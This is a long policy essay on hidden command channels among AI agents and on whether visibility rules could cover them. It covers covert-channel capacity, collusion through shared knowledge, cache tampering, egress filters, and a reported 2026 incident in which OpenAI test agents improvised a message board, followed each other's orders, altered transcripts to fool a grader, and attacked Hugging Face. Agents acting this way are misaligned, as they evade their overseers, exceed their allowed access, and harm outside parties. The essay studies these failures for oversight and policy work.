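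Noise doesn't help much either. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get information through reliably as long as the sender has any effect on the system, however small. If noise flipped one bit in ten, the capacity would fall by a little under half, and transmission would take about 150 seconds instead of 80, or somewhat more in practice.

Short messages are also harder to detect. Anderson points out that the more traffic a warden sees, the better he can estimate what normal traffic looks like, and the less a prisoner can safely alter. An eight-bit order may need only a few messages, but someone stealing a large file has to hide many bits and so gives the overseer plenty of evidence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) covers such a theft, in which a thief smuggles out a model's weights inside its ordinary answers.

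The order can be short only because the recipient already has a list of the 256 possible orders. Someone had to put that list there, and an overseer might find it in the firmware or, with more difficulty, in the weights.

### Limits on information and limits on harm

Capable AI agents may be able to manage without a planted list. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returns to Lampson's bill and supposes that the customer can no longer calculate it. The billing routine is part of a complicated proprietary program, and the customer can check only that the total looks about right. This rules out masking. The customer's one remaining guarantee is that the owner learns no more than the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt argues from four premises that this guarantee may be worth very little:

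1. Some capacity always remains if the system is to be useful, because nobody can fully specify or certify how a trained agent will behave.
2. The agents at both ends are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what a message will achieve.
3. They share enough knowledge of the world to settle on the same damaging fact without discussing it.
4. Some damaging facts take very few bits to convey, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis.

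The agents can therefore use whatever capacity remains to send the most harmful fact. In the extreme case, they need only a single bit. He writes mostly about leaks but adds that a tiny signal can also trigger a damaging joint action, so his point applies to commands too.

The premise about remaining capacity is hard to dispute, since an agent that could send only one possible message would be useless. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports experiments in which capable agents could communicate covertly even though a monitor inspected every message.

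The premise about strategic agents is less new than it may seem. A dishonest owner in 1973 could have written a service that leaked only the customer's credit score. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already measure leaks by their value to an adversary, and already know that the amount of information leaked can differ from the harm it does. With trained agents, though, nobody has to decide in advance which fact to send.

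Shared knowledge is probably the weakest part of the argument. It relies on Schelling points, which are obvious choices that people make without consulting each other, such as meeting at the main station in a strange city. Two agents might easily agree that the credit score is the most sensitive item in a file. But they must also agree on which bills mean a good score and which a bad one, and nothing about a bill makes that obvious. Schroeder de Witt cites evidence that language models converge on the same choices in coordination games, but also preliminary work in which success seemed to depend on shared materials and repeated contact.

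He gives three conditions, any one of which is enough for a capacity limit to still protect the customer. The first is that the sender is not strategic. The second is that the two ends lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact. The third is that the remaining capacity is smaller than the *entropy* of the most harmful fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it. An ordinary limit often meets the third condition when the harm is spread over a whole database, but the condition is very strict for a single fact. If one customer in a hundred has a particular diagnosis, the entropy of whether a given customer has it is only about 0.08 bits, so the limit would have to be below that for each customer.

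The company with twelve agents could try to reduce what they share, which is a great deal if all twelve run on one model. Buying models from several developers would presumably help somewhat, although those models will have learned from much of the same public text. Lampson held that a confined program must keep no memory from one job to the next. Clearing the agents' memories would also stop them from building up habits together, but it would make them worse at their work.

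### Auditors and stronger monitors

Auditors sometimes look for a secret arrangement by pretending to be part of it. The warden in Simmons's puzzle lets the letters through partly because he hopes to fool a prisoner with a forgery, but this fails if the prisoners can authenticate their letters. Schroeder de Witt expects that once AI agents can authenticate their hidden messages, an overseer won't be able to pose as one of them, and the test will find nothing whether or not a channel exists. The xz backdoor already defeated testers in this way.

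Not every hidden channel has this protection. Schroeder de Witt mentions a recent method that lets agents agree on a secret key without prior arrangement, and notes that it does not stop impostors. An overseer who has recorded a genuine message might also replay it to a copy of the receiving agent and observe what the copy does. The message would still pass the agent's check, unless the agent rejects repeats.

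More capable models make better monitors, but Schroeder de Witt thinks the overseer gains less from them than the agents do. A better monitor can read messages, probe agents and reduce channel capacity more effectively, but agents can respond by obscuring what they write, authenticating their partners and sending only the few bits that matter. The agents' own gains directly help them build hidden channels and choose what to send.

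He offers no measurements, so this shows that the two sides improve at different things but not which side gains more. His survey gives overseers some encouragement, because the known methods of sending undetectable messages assume a monitor that only reads, and none has a principled guarantee against one that deliberately alters the traffic. Agents could resend whatever got lost, but that would create more traffic to study. An overseer can also use a capable model to work out which actions would do the most harm, and then remove the agents' ability to take them. Schroeder de Witt similarly recommends designing systems so that any communication that remains cannot cause unacceptable harm. The payment limit on the invoices agent is a small example.

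### Agents that exchange internal states

All of this assumes that an overseer can read the messages. Agents usually communicate in text, which the receiving agent processes from the beginning, without access to the sender's internal calculations. *KVMARK* (2026) describes an alternative for agents built on the same model architecture. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. One agent can pass this cache to another, which continues as if it had done the earlier work itself. The cache consists of numbers that people can't read.

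Developers have good reasons to let agents pass caches instead of text, because doing so can make answers more accurate. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested groups of agents that each held part of the evidence for a question and passed what they knew to a coordinator. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, groups that passed caches answered 45.0% of 7,405 questions exactly right, against 24.4% for groups that used text. On a harder set of 65 problems, the figures were 33.8% and 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

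In the set of 65 problems, the agents passed about 279 megabytes of cache per problem. The channel that carries one bit every ten seconds would need about 700 years to carry that much data. The agents need most of the cache for their work, so hidden messages can't use all of it, but an 8-bit command would take up very little.

Each agent also sent the coordinator a short statement that a verifier could read. Brito and Baquero found that the verifier missed tampering with the cache because the statements still looked plausible. In one attack, they altered a single agent's cache while keeping the numbers within their normal range. The share of exact answers fell from 32.3% to 7.7%, and their check for abnormal caches detected nothing. This was closer to sabotage than command, since the attacker did not choose the wrong answers. When a compromised agent argued for a particular wrong answer,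 the coordinator gave that answer in 27 of 65 cases, but the overall loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

The proposed remedy is a cryptographic tag that ties each cache to its sender, its session and the visible statement sent with it. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered after sending. The tag does not protect against a compromised sender, which can put a valid tag on a harmful cache.

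*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each internal state that one agent sends to another, along with the receiving agent's next public action. An investigator can then compare what happens when the state arrives, when a harmless one replaces it and when the system blocks it. If the suspicious action occurs only when the original state arrives, that state probably caused it.

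The test used simulated auctions in which some bidders had a secret plan to keep prices down. Bidders who coordinated through internal states made low bids more often than independent bidders did, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. A monitor trained only on innocent exchanges rated a collusive exchange as more suspicious than an innocent one 99.3% of the time when the agents ran on the same family of models, and 85.4% when they did not.

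These results probably overstate how well the monitor works, because they include bidders who colluded in open text, and because the hidden signal was fixed and the receiving agent had been told to expect it. Monitoring would also require more checking in practice. In a market of 100 bidders, Kaur and colleagues had to check at most 20 of the 9,900 possible directed pairs (0.2%), but only because they knew which bidders were in the cartel.

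Keeping the records could also be expensive. The bidders passed one compact state at a time, but a company whose agents passed full caches of 279 megabytes would produce 279 gigabytes of records for every thousand tasks. An overseer could instead require agents to communicate in text, which people can read, but this would sacrifice some accuracy and speed.

### Filters on outgoing messages

When agents communicate in text, an overseer can alter their messages as well as read them. During the Second World War, American postal censors rephrased telegrams in case the wording was a code. Anderson tells of one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" An overseer who knows the traffic as well as the agents do, and can cleanly separate the hidden part from the rest, can replace the hidden part with noise. Otherwise, the overseer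 may only be able to slow the hidden communication.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a modern version from the software company Enclawed, in which every message an agent sends passes through one checkpoint. The checkpoint removes variations that make no difference to the reader, replaces interchangeable wordings with a standard one, and can release messages on a fixed schedule. It also estimates how many hidden bits each destination might have received so far, and delays or stops suspicious messages when that estimate exceeds a limit.

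Metere tested the filter by building working hidden channels and measuring how much a receiver could still recover. With the default settings, the filter reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60.2% on average, but that average includes some channels it closed completely and four it left fully open. An attacker who knew this would use one of the four, though the filter flagged every attempt to use them. With every stage switched on, the reduction was 100%.

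The 100% figure applies to the channels that Metere built and may not hold for others. Schroeder de Witt notes that rewording a text does not remove a message carried by its meaning rather than its wording. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), which tests similar protection, warns that failing to recover a whole message does not establish that nothing leaked. For example, a test that requires the exact message counts the transmission as failed even if the receiver gets 99 of 100 bits right.

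Full enforcement is off by default because it interferes with honest work. The filter may rewrite or block tables, long code or attached files, and a fixed schedule makes people wait. *STEGOGUARD-LM* reports the effect on quality separately for the messages the protection changed, so that the many unchanged messages do not hide any loss of quality from rewriting.

The filter has an optional stage in which a language model rephrases each message. This removes more hidden content than fixed rules can, but it is slower and more expensive, and the rephrasing model is open to prompt injection. That model can also change what every other agent is told, so whoever controls it has a new command channel. A visibility rule would have to cover the filter as well as the agents.

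Pictures are harder to clean than text. Closing one image channel would have ruined the pictures, so Metere could only limit it to 3 bits per picture, and three pictures are still enough to convey one of 256 commands. Pictures and recordings signed by an approved source skip the filter, so anyone who controls such a source can hide anything in them.

Metere concedes that even with every stage on, an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. If the schedule allows one message every ten seconds and the agent may skip its turn, it can send up to one bit per turn, enough to signal one of 256 orders in 80 seconds. Filler messages could hide the skipped turns, but Metere leaves them off by default because they are intrusive.

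## Channels that agents set up themselves

People or companies set up most of the hidden channels described so far. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI set up one that no human had designed and used it to assign work to one another. The visibility rule covers every command channel, but a company would struggle to declare one that its agents improvised.

### A package repository used as a message board

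Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI put each agent in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without direct internet access, and intended the agents to work alone.

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a repository that stores software packages and fetches new ones on request. They all shared one copy, which did not keep different users' activity separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the minimal permission needed to install a package also let an agent create folders whose names other agents could read. They spent six days at OpenAI examining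 the records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the repository and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

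The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would read the records of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they tried to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

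A register of command channels could have accurately listed Artifactory as the place where agents get packages and still had no entries for messages between agents. Yet when 1,200 agents can all read and write in one place, there are 1,438,800 possible pairs of sender and receiver.

### Whether the messages were commands

The board was a command channel only if agents reliably did things on request that they would not have done anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that one coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinating agent.

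These figures show that orders reached agents, but not how often the agents carried them out. Better evidence that agents followed orders comes from experiments in which they risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and the first agent's written reasoning ends with a decision to go ahead. It probably wouldn't have made that sacrifice without being asked.

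OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, treating the message as authorisation.

The number of agents that joined the attack is weaker evidence of command. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, but only 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour. Many would probably have joined just from reading the board's posts about the attack. Some agents refused to take part, and a proposal to email the owner of a dataset was dropped after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

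Nobody has measured how often agents obeyed a typical order, so we don't know how reliably any one agent would obey another. But a coordinator that can ask hundreds of agents needs only a few to comply.

The agents also set up a channel that was clearly for commands. According to OpenAI's technical report, they placed software on Hugging Face's servers that fetched commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agents could thus control the company's machines through a service for sharing data.

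### Who the operator was

OpenAI says that "no human directed" the agents' actions, but the coordinating agent was an operator of any agent that reliably followed its assignments. No single agent commanded the whole network. The coordinator assigned much of the earlier work but played only a minor part in organising the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took the lead.

The agents themselves couldn't always tell who was giving the orders, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Several agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted 19 agents that had published keys by the end of that day, and 429 signed messages. A signature could show that a message came from the same agent as an earlier one, but not that anyone had given that agent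 authority.

OpenAI was also an operator, since it wrote the agents' instructions and could stop them. But those instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when it reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI is the obvious party to hold responsible for what its agents did, but doing so does not make the channel visible, because OpenAI can declare only the channels it knows about.

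The rule as worded covers channels that agents set up themselves, because it applies no matter who created the channel. A narrower rule that required owners to declare the channels they had set up would not cover the agents' channels.

The channel was also more like the forgotten login than a deliberately concealed backdoor. The messages were cramped but mostly readable, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

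### Ten weeks of warnings

The July board was not the first. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice back to May, when it was training new research models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file | Nothing yet |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet | The team's observations did not lead to an effective response |
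| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages |
| July 8 | Agents set up new boards | Nothing yet |
| July 19–20 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials | Staff stopped the evaluation, linked it to the Hugging Face attack and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

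OpenAI disabled those repositories 69 days after the first note. Some of its staff had recognised what the board was in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. When the overseer is a company, one team can therefore see a channel that is hidden from the people with the power to close it.

Side effects of the agents' activity set off the alerts and caused the outage, much as side effects exposed the Vodafone intruders and the xz backdoor. OpenAI now believes it could have done better by monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. It had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. It reports that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI drew on hindsight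 about this incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation.

Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages but didn't remove the agents' tendency to leave them. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while an earlier board was in use, and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official tool, and that training then reinforced it. If so, the model's weights were part of the cause.

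### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give a formal start date of June 26 but reviewed almost nothing from before July 7. The boards used in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were outside their scope.

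Even within that week, the investigators needed several attempts to get a nearly complete record. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. They drew a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts left out most of the relevant agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six.

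The evidence was incomplete because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, and agents had also left messages elsewhere in Artifactory and on outside services. By the time OpenAI copied the main board's contents on July 20, agents had gained enough access to delete or edit messages. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded but could not rule it out.

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so that the record of an action did not match what the agent had done. The agents wanted to fool the automated grader, and all the alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Subtler ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. The two accounts can both be right if those logs differ from the transcripts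 that the investigators received, or if OpenAI observed different attempts. In either case, an overseer needs records that agents cannot alter without being detected.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The message counts and the existence of the board are therefore better supported than the findings about motives.

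### An isolation failure or a lasting problem

There is a strong case that this was an ordinary failure of isolation, which engineers already know how to prevent. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a service that did not separate its users, and it let an evaluation continue after staff discovered the message board. It could have given each agent a private, read-only set of packages. After the incident, it removed Artifactory from the research environment and began putting high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation.

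The other view is that useful shared services always leave routes like this one. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about, but agents had a new message board running within three days of the rebuild. Two boards appeared about five hours apart on July 8, and the agent that started the more popular one did not know about the other. Even ordinary package requests had left traces in the shared store, and agents had first noticed one another through those traces. Wijk and colleagues report that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

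The first view is more convincing for tests like ExploitGym. The agents had no legitimate reason to share anything, and their other message boards relied on Artifactory or on internet access that OpenAI had not meant them to have. Proper isolation would have closed most or perhaps all of these routes.

It is much less convincing for a working network. In the company with twelve agents, the invoices agent has to read records that the orders agent writes, and it couldn't do so if each agent had a private copy. Replacing free text with fixed fields would reduce how much the channel can carry, but a command may need only a few bits.

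OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. If this works, agents that find a message board will be less likely to obey what they read there. OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But that test measured break-ins, and an agent can leave a message in a shared folder without breaking into anything.

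## What a visibility rule would have to cover

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board whose messages were mostly readable. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July still did not know about the board. Whether it counts as visible to OpenAI depends on the definition of "visible", so a rule would have to define the term before anyone could comply with it.

### Four things to know about a channel

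An overseer can know four different things about a command channel:

- Existence: that someone could use this route to command a node.
- Holder: who is able to use it.
- Content: what they have sent through it.
- Effect: what a node did because of it that it would not otherwise have done.

Knowing that a channel exists, who controls it, or what it carries does not guarantee knowing the other two. After testing a bus in a mine, the transit operator Ruter knew that the bus had an update connection and that the manufacturer, Yutong, controlled it, but not what Yutong might send. Readers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could see every post but could not tell who had written it. When agents pass each other caches instead of text, an overseer may have a complete record of the content but be unable to read it.

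An order's effect is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires comparing what the node did with what it would have done anyway. Most logs record only that an order arrived and an action followed. To show that the order caused the action, an investigator usually has to rerun the agent without the order. In the Qwen case, Check Point similarly reran the agent without parts of the input.

The visibility rule as worded requires disclosing only that a channel exists, which is too little. An entry for "remote login" is not much use if it omits the former contractor who still has the password. A sensible minimum is to disclose that each channel exists and who can use it, and, for channels that could do serious harm, also what commands they carry and what those commands do.

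### Who has to see it, and when

The overseer might be the owner, an affected user, an independent auditor, a regulator or the public, and might see the channel before deployment, during use or afterwards. Four facts, five possible overseers and three times make 60 combinations for each channel, and a rule that says only that channels must be "visible" doesn't specify which combinations it requires.

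Most of the 60 answers should probably be no. Publishing the network addresses of a company's management controllers would help intruders more than customers. A customer whose delivery went astray needs to know that an agent made the decision and which company is responsible for it, but doesn't need a list of controllers. A regulator may need the register and the records of serious incidents, but not a live copy of everyone's messages. Some channels, such as lawful wiretaps, have to stay hidden from the people they affect because they are useless if the target knows about them.

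Before deployment there are no commands to record, so an overseer can check only whether a channel exists and who holds access to it. Seeing commands as they are sent helps only if someone can react in time. An overseer can review commands afterwards only while the records last. Vodafone's switches, for example, kept their transaction logs for five days.

### The records for seven kinds of channel

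A rule covering the routes described so far would need at least these records. The last column applies the rule to the company with four servers and twelve agents.

| Kind of channel | Record that would have to exist | Who could supply it | In the four-server network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine management | Every controller, login and account that can change a server, who holds the credentials, and when they used them | The owner; the manufacturer for built-in accounts | 8 routes |
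| Software updates | Every source that can install software, who approves it, and what changed in each version | The supplier; the owner for approvals | 4 routes, plus new versions of the model |
| Agent instructions | Everyone able to write to each input, and the text the agent received | The owner; the model's developer and the tools' suppliers for the text they add | 48 inputs |
| Model provenance | Where the weights came from, who trained them on what data, and every later change | The model's developer | One record, if all twelve agents share a model |
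| Agent-to-agent messages | Sender, recipient and content, including anything left in shared files | The owner, for the routes it knows about | Up to 132 directed pairs |
| Delegated authority | Who gave which power to whom, on whose behalf and until when | The person or agent that delegates, or the software that grants permissions | Changes with every task |
| Dormant or emergency access | Every function or credential that could command a node although nobody is using it | The manufacturer or developer; for a planted backdoor, only the people who know of it | Unknown |

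The 192 routes counted at the start cover only four of these rows. The other three have no fixed number of routes. One of them is delegated authority, in which one party passes a power to another. For example, a manager lets the orders agent issue refunds, and that agent asks the invoices agent to pay them. Twelve agents could form 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 chains of three, too many to usefully list in advance. Software would have to record each chain as it formed.

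The owner can supply most of the records for machine management and for messages between agents, but depends on suppliers for records of updates, provenance and dormant access. Even among the 48 inputs, 12 are for system messages, and possibly only the model's developer knows what those messages contain.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense once had a numerical rule about hidden channels in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which it issued in 1983 and made a standard in 1985. Most people called the criteria the Orange Book after the cover, as Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*. Evaluators used them to sort computer systems into classes, and only systems in the upper classes had to address covert channels.

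| Class | Search for covert channels | Auditing of covert channels |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, B1 | None | None |
| B2 | A thorough search for storage channels, with the maximum capacity of each | Events that could be used to exploit known storage channels |
| B3 | The same for all covert channels, including those that use timing | As for B2, with an alert when suspicious events accumulate |
| A1 | As for B3, using formal methods (mathematical analysis of the design) | As for B3 |

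*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the book, suggested limits on channel capacity. It called more than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal could print it. Less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. The system should be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The chapter acknowledged that some slow channels were built too deeply into a system to remove without making it worse for everyone.

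These figures were reasonable for protecting files, but a channel slow enough to escape auditing could deliver a very short command within a couple of minutes.

The Orange Book's main omission, for this purpose, is in its rules about who may read what. A program cleared for secret material could read secret files and anything less sensitive, because the rules were meant to stop secrets from flowing down, and they didn't stop information from flowing up. An AI agent with a top-secret clearance could have read a public web page with a planted instruction without breaking any of them. The book therefore leaves out most of the row for agent instructions, and it has nothing on model weights. It did better on maintenance and updates. From C2 upward, systems had to be able to record what operators and administrators did. A1 also required a way to check that each update matched the maker's master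 copy, though that check would not have revealed anything the maker had put in the master copy.

The US criteria once required covert channel analysis for every system in their top three classes. The United States later combined these criteria with Canadian and European ones to make the Common Criteria, as *CC Documentation* recounts. Covert channel analysis at first had its own heading there. A note from June 2005, *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, describes a draft that made it one possible part of the general search for vulnerabilities, and only for products that control the flow of information. The revision aimed to cut work that added little assurance, though the note doesn't give that as the reason for this change.

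### SC-31 and the standard baselines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogues security measures, called controls, in SP 800-53. Of these, SC-31 is the closest descendant of the Orange Book. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a copy of the text, the main duty is to "Perform a covert channel analysis" to identify possible storage or timing channels, and then to estimate their maximum capacity. Optional additions are testing some of the channels, reducing their capacity to a level the organisation chooses, and measuring them in the working system.

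Organisations usually start from a baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* omits SC-31 from all three and from its separate privacy baseline. An organisation can therefore apply the full high-impact baseline without looking for covert channels. It can choose to add SC-31, which the accompanying guidance suggests where information might cross between security domains, for instance in a system that holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks.

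All three baselines cover some of the other rows, namely the inventory of components and the rules for remote maintenance. But none includes the more detailed requirement to log and review remote maintenance sessions, or the controls for provenance and for detecting unauthorised commands. All three also omit the control against unencrypted passwords and keys embedded in software, which bears on the kind of flaw NVIDIA had to fix.

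NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through "overlays", which are selections of controls for particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) At that time, the only draft overlay on the project's page was an outline for predictive AI, so the two overlays most relevant to the twelve agents were not available.

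### The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, and that those people can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar.

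These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as lifts.

Even then, the Act's high-risk duties would probably not cover any of the 192 routes in the four-server network, because handling orders, invoices and customers' questions is not normally a high-risk use. An agent that began assessing customers' creditworthiness would probably be covered. Its logs could record the messages it received and what it did with them, but might not record a login to its server's management controller, a trigger in its weights or an emergency account that nobody had used. The stop button would also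 be a command channel, although a narrow one that the owner could easily list.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, and most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. Annex I requires products, where relevant to their risks, to provide security information by "recording and monitoring relevant internal activity", including access to data and functions, though users may opt out. Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Regulators can ask for this list, but manufacturers don't have to give it to customers.

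The list only has to include top-level components. OpenSSH did not use xz directly, but some versions of Linux connected the two through another program, so a list for OpenSSH that stopped at the top level could have omitted xz, the component with the backdoor.

The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates, which should install automatically by default where suitable, with a way to opt out. This is sensible, since unpatched machines are easy to break into, but it means many manufacturers must keep a command channel open. Customers should at least know that the channel exists and who controls it.

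The Act would miss a good deal of the example network:

- The four servers, apart from the duty to report exploited flaws and serious incidents, if their makers sold them before December 2027 and have not substantially modified them since.
- The twelve agents, if the company built them for its own use and does not sell them.
- A model that the agents reach over the internet, in most cases, because the Act covers online services mainly where a product depends on them.
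- Messages and delegated authority between the agents.

It would not have helped Ruter either, because it exempts motor vehicles that have their own EU safety rules.

### Identifiers and activity records for agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They assess three proposed measures designed for agents. An agent identifier shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and an activity log records it for later. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that identifiers also show "which developer is accountable".

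These proposals impose no duty on anyone. Chan and colleagues stop short of calling for immediate adoption because they worry that the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data. According to their paper, the deployer, the company that runs an agent and offers it to users, can generally see everything the agent produces. It can in principle also see everything the agent receives, but may choose not to store it, out of respect for users' privacy. The supplier of a tool sees only the requests that reach that tool. If the invoices agent reads a planted instruction in an email and then calls a payment service, the service's log will contain a normal payment request and no sign of the email.

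*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that makers can design agents to record everything they do automatically, which is an advantage over human employees. It still finds visibility limited, partly because agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring can't handle.

An identifier only partly serves the visibility rule, because it shows which agent acted but not who got it to act. Grok would have had the same identifier before and after somebody changed its prompt. In the four-server network, identifiers and logs would help with the 132 pairs of agents and with calls to outside tools, but they would miss the 12 management routes and anything in the weights. They could also miss new agents, because an agent can start copies of itself or train another model, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had done so.

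### Guidance on AI agents from 2026

The most complete official list so far comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May. Several of its recommendations match rows of the scope table:

- For messages between agents, "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions".
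- For agent instructions, "cryptographic signing for authorised commands and instructions".
- For delegated authority, no unapproved delegation without an expiry time and "recorded grant chains".
- For software from outside suppliers, a registry of trusted components and a list of the tools and versions that agents may use.

It also recommends a registry of agents, which the organisation should "periodically reconcile" with the agents that are running, and says systems should refuse access to any agent or key missing from the registry. These checks would catch an unknown agent but not an unknown route between known agents. OpenAI itself launched all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, so it could have registered them all and still had no entry for the board. A log of their interactions would have helped only if somebody had realised that folder names in a package repository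 were messages.

The guidance warns that agents may start other agents or pass on tasks in ways that operators can't always see, and that tools may act outside the area the organisation monitors. It has little on where a model's weights came from beyond advice to use trusted suppliers, and it does not ask manufacturers to declare dormant functions. It is also only advice. It does not rely on visibility alone, since it recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

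Later Australian documents add emergency controls. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to have "visibility into agent activities, decision-making processes and system interactions" and a way to halt agents. The government's standard, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for "kill switches, rollback, and secure decommissioning". It also recommends central oversight points called "control towers", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

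Kill switches, rollbacks and control towers are good precautions, but each may add a command channel. Someone with a kill switch for twelve agents can stop them all, and someone who can restore an earlier version of an agent can also bring back its flaws. If a control tower can instruct agents as well as watch them, it may be the most powerful operator in the network. Overseers would therefore have to list their own controls, which they may be tempted to treat as exempt.

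### How broadly to define a command channel

None of these rules covers all seven rows. A new rule could try to cover them all by defining "command channel" in general terms, but a narrow definition leaves out real control and a broad one includes nearly everything.

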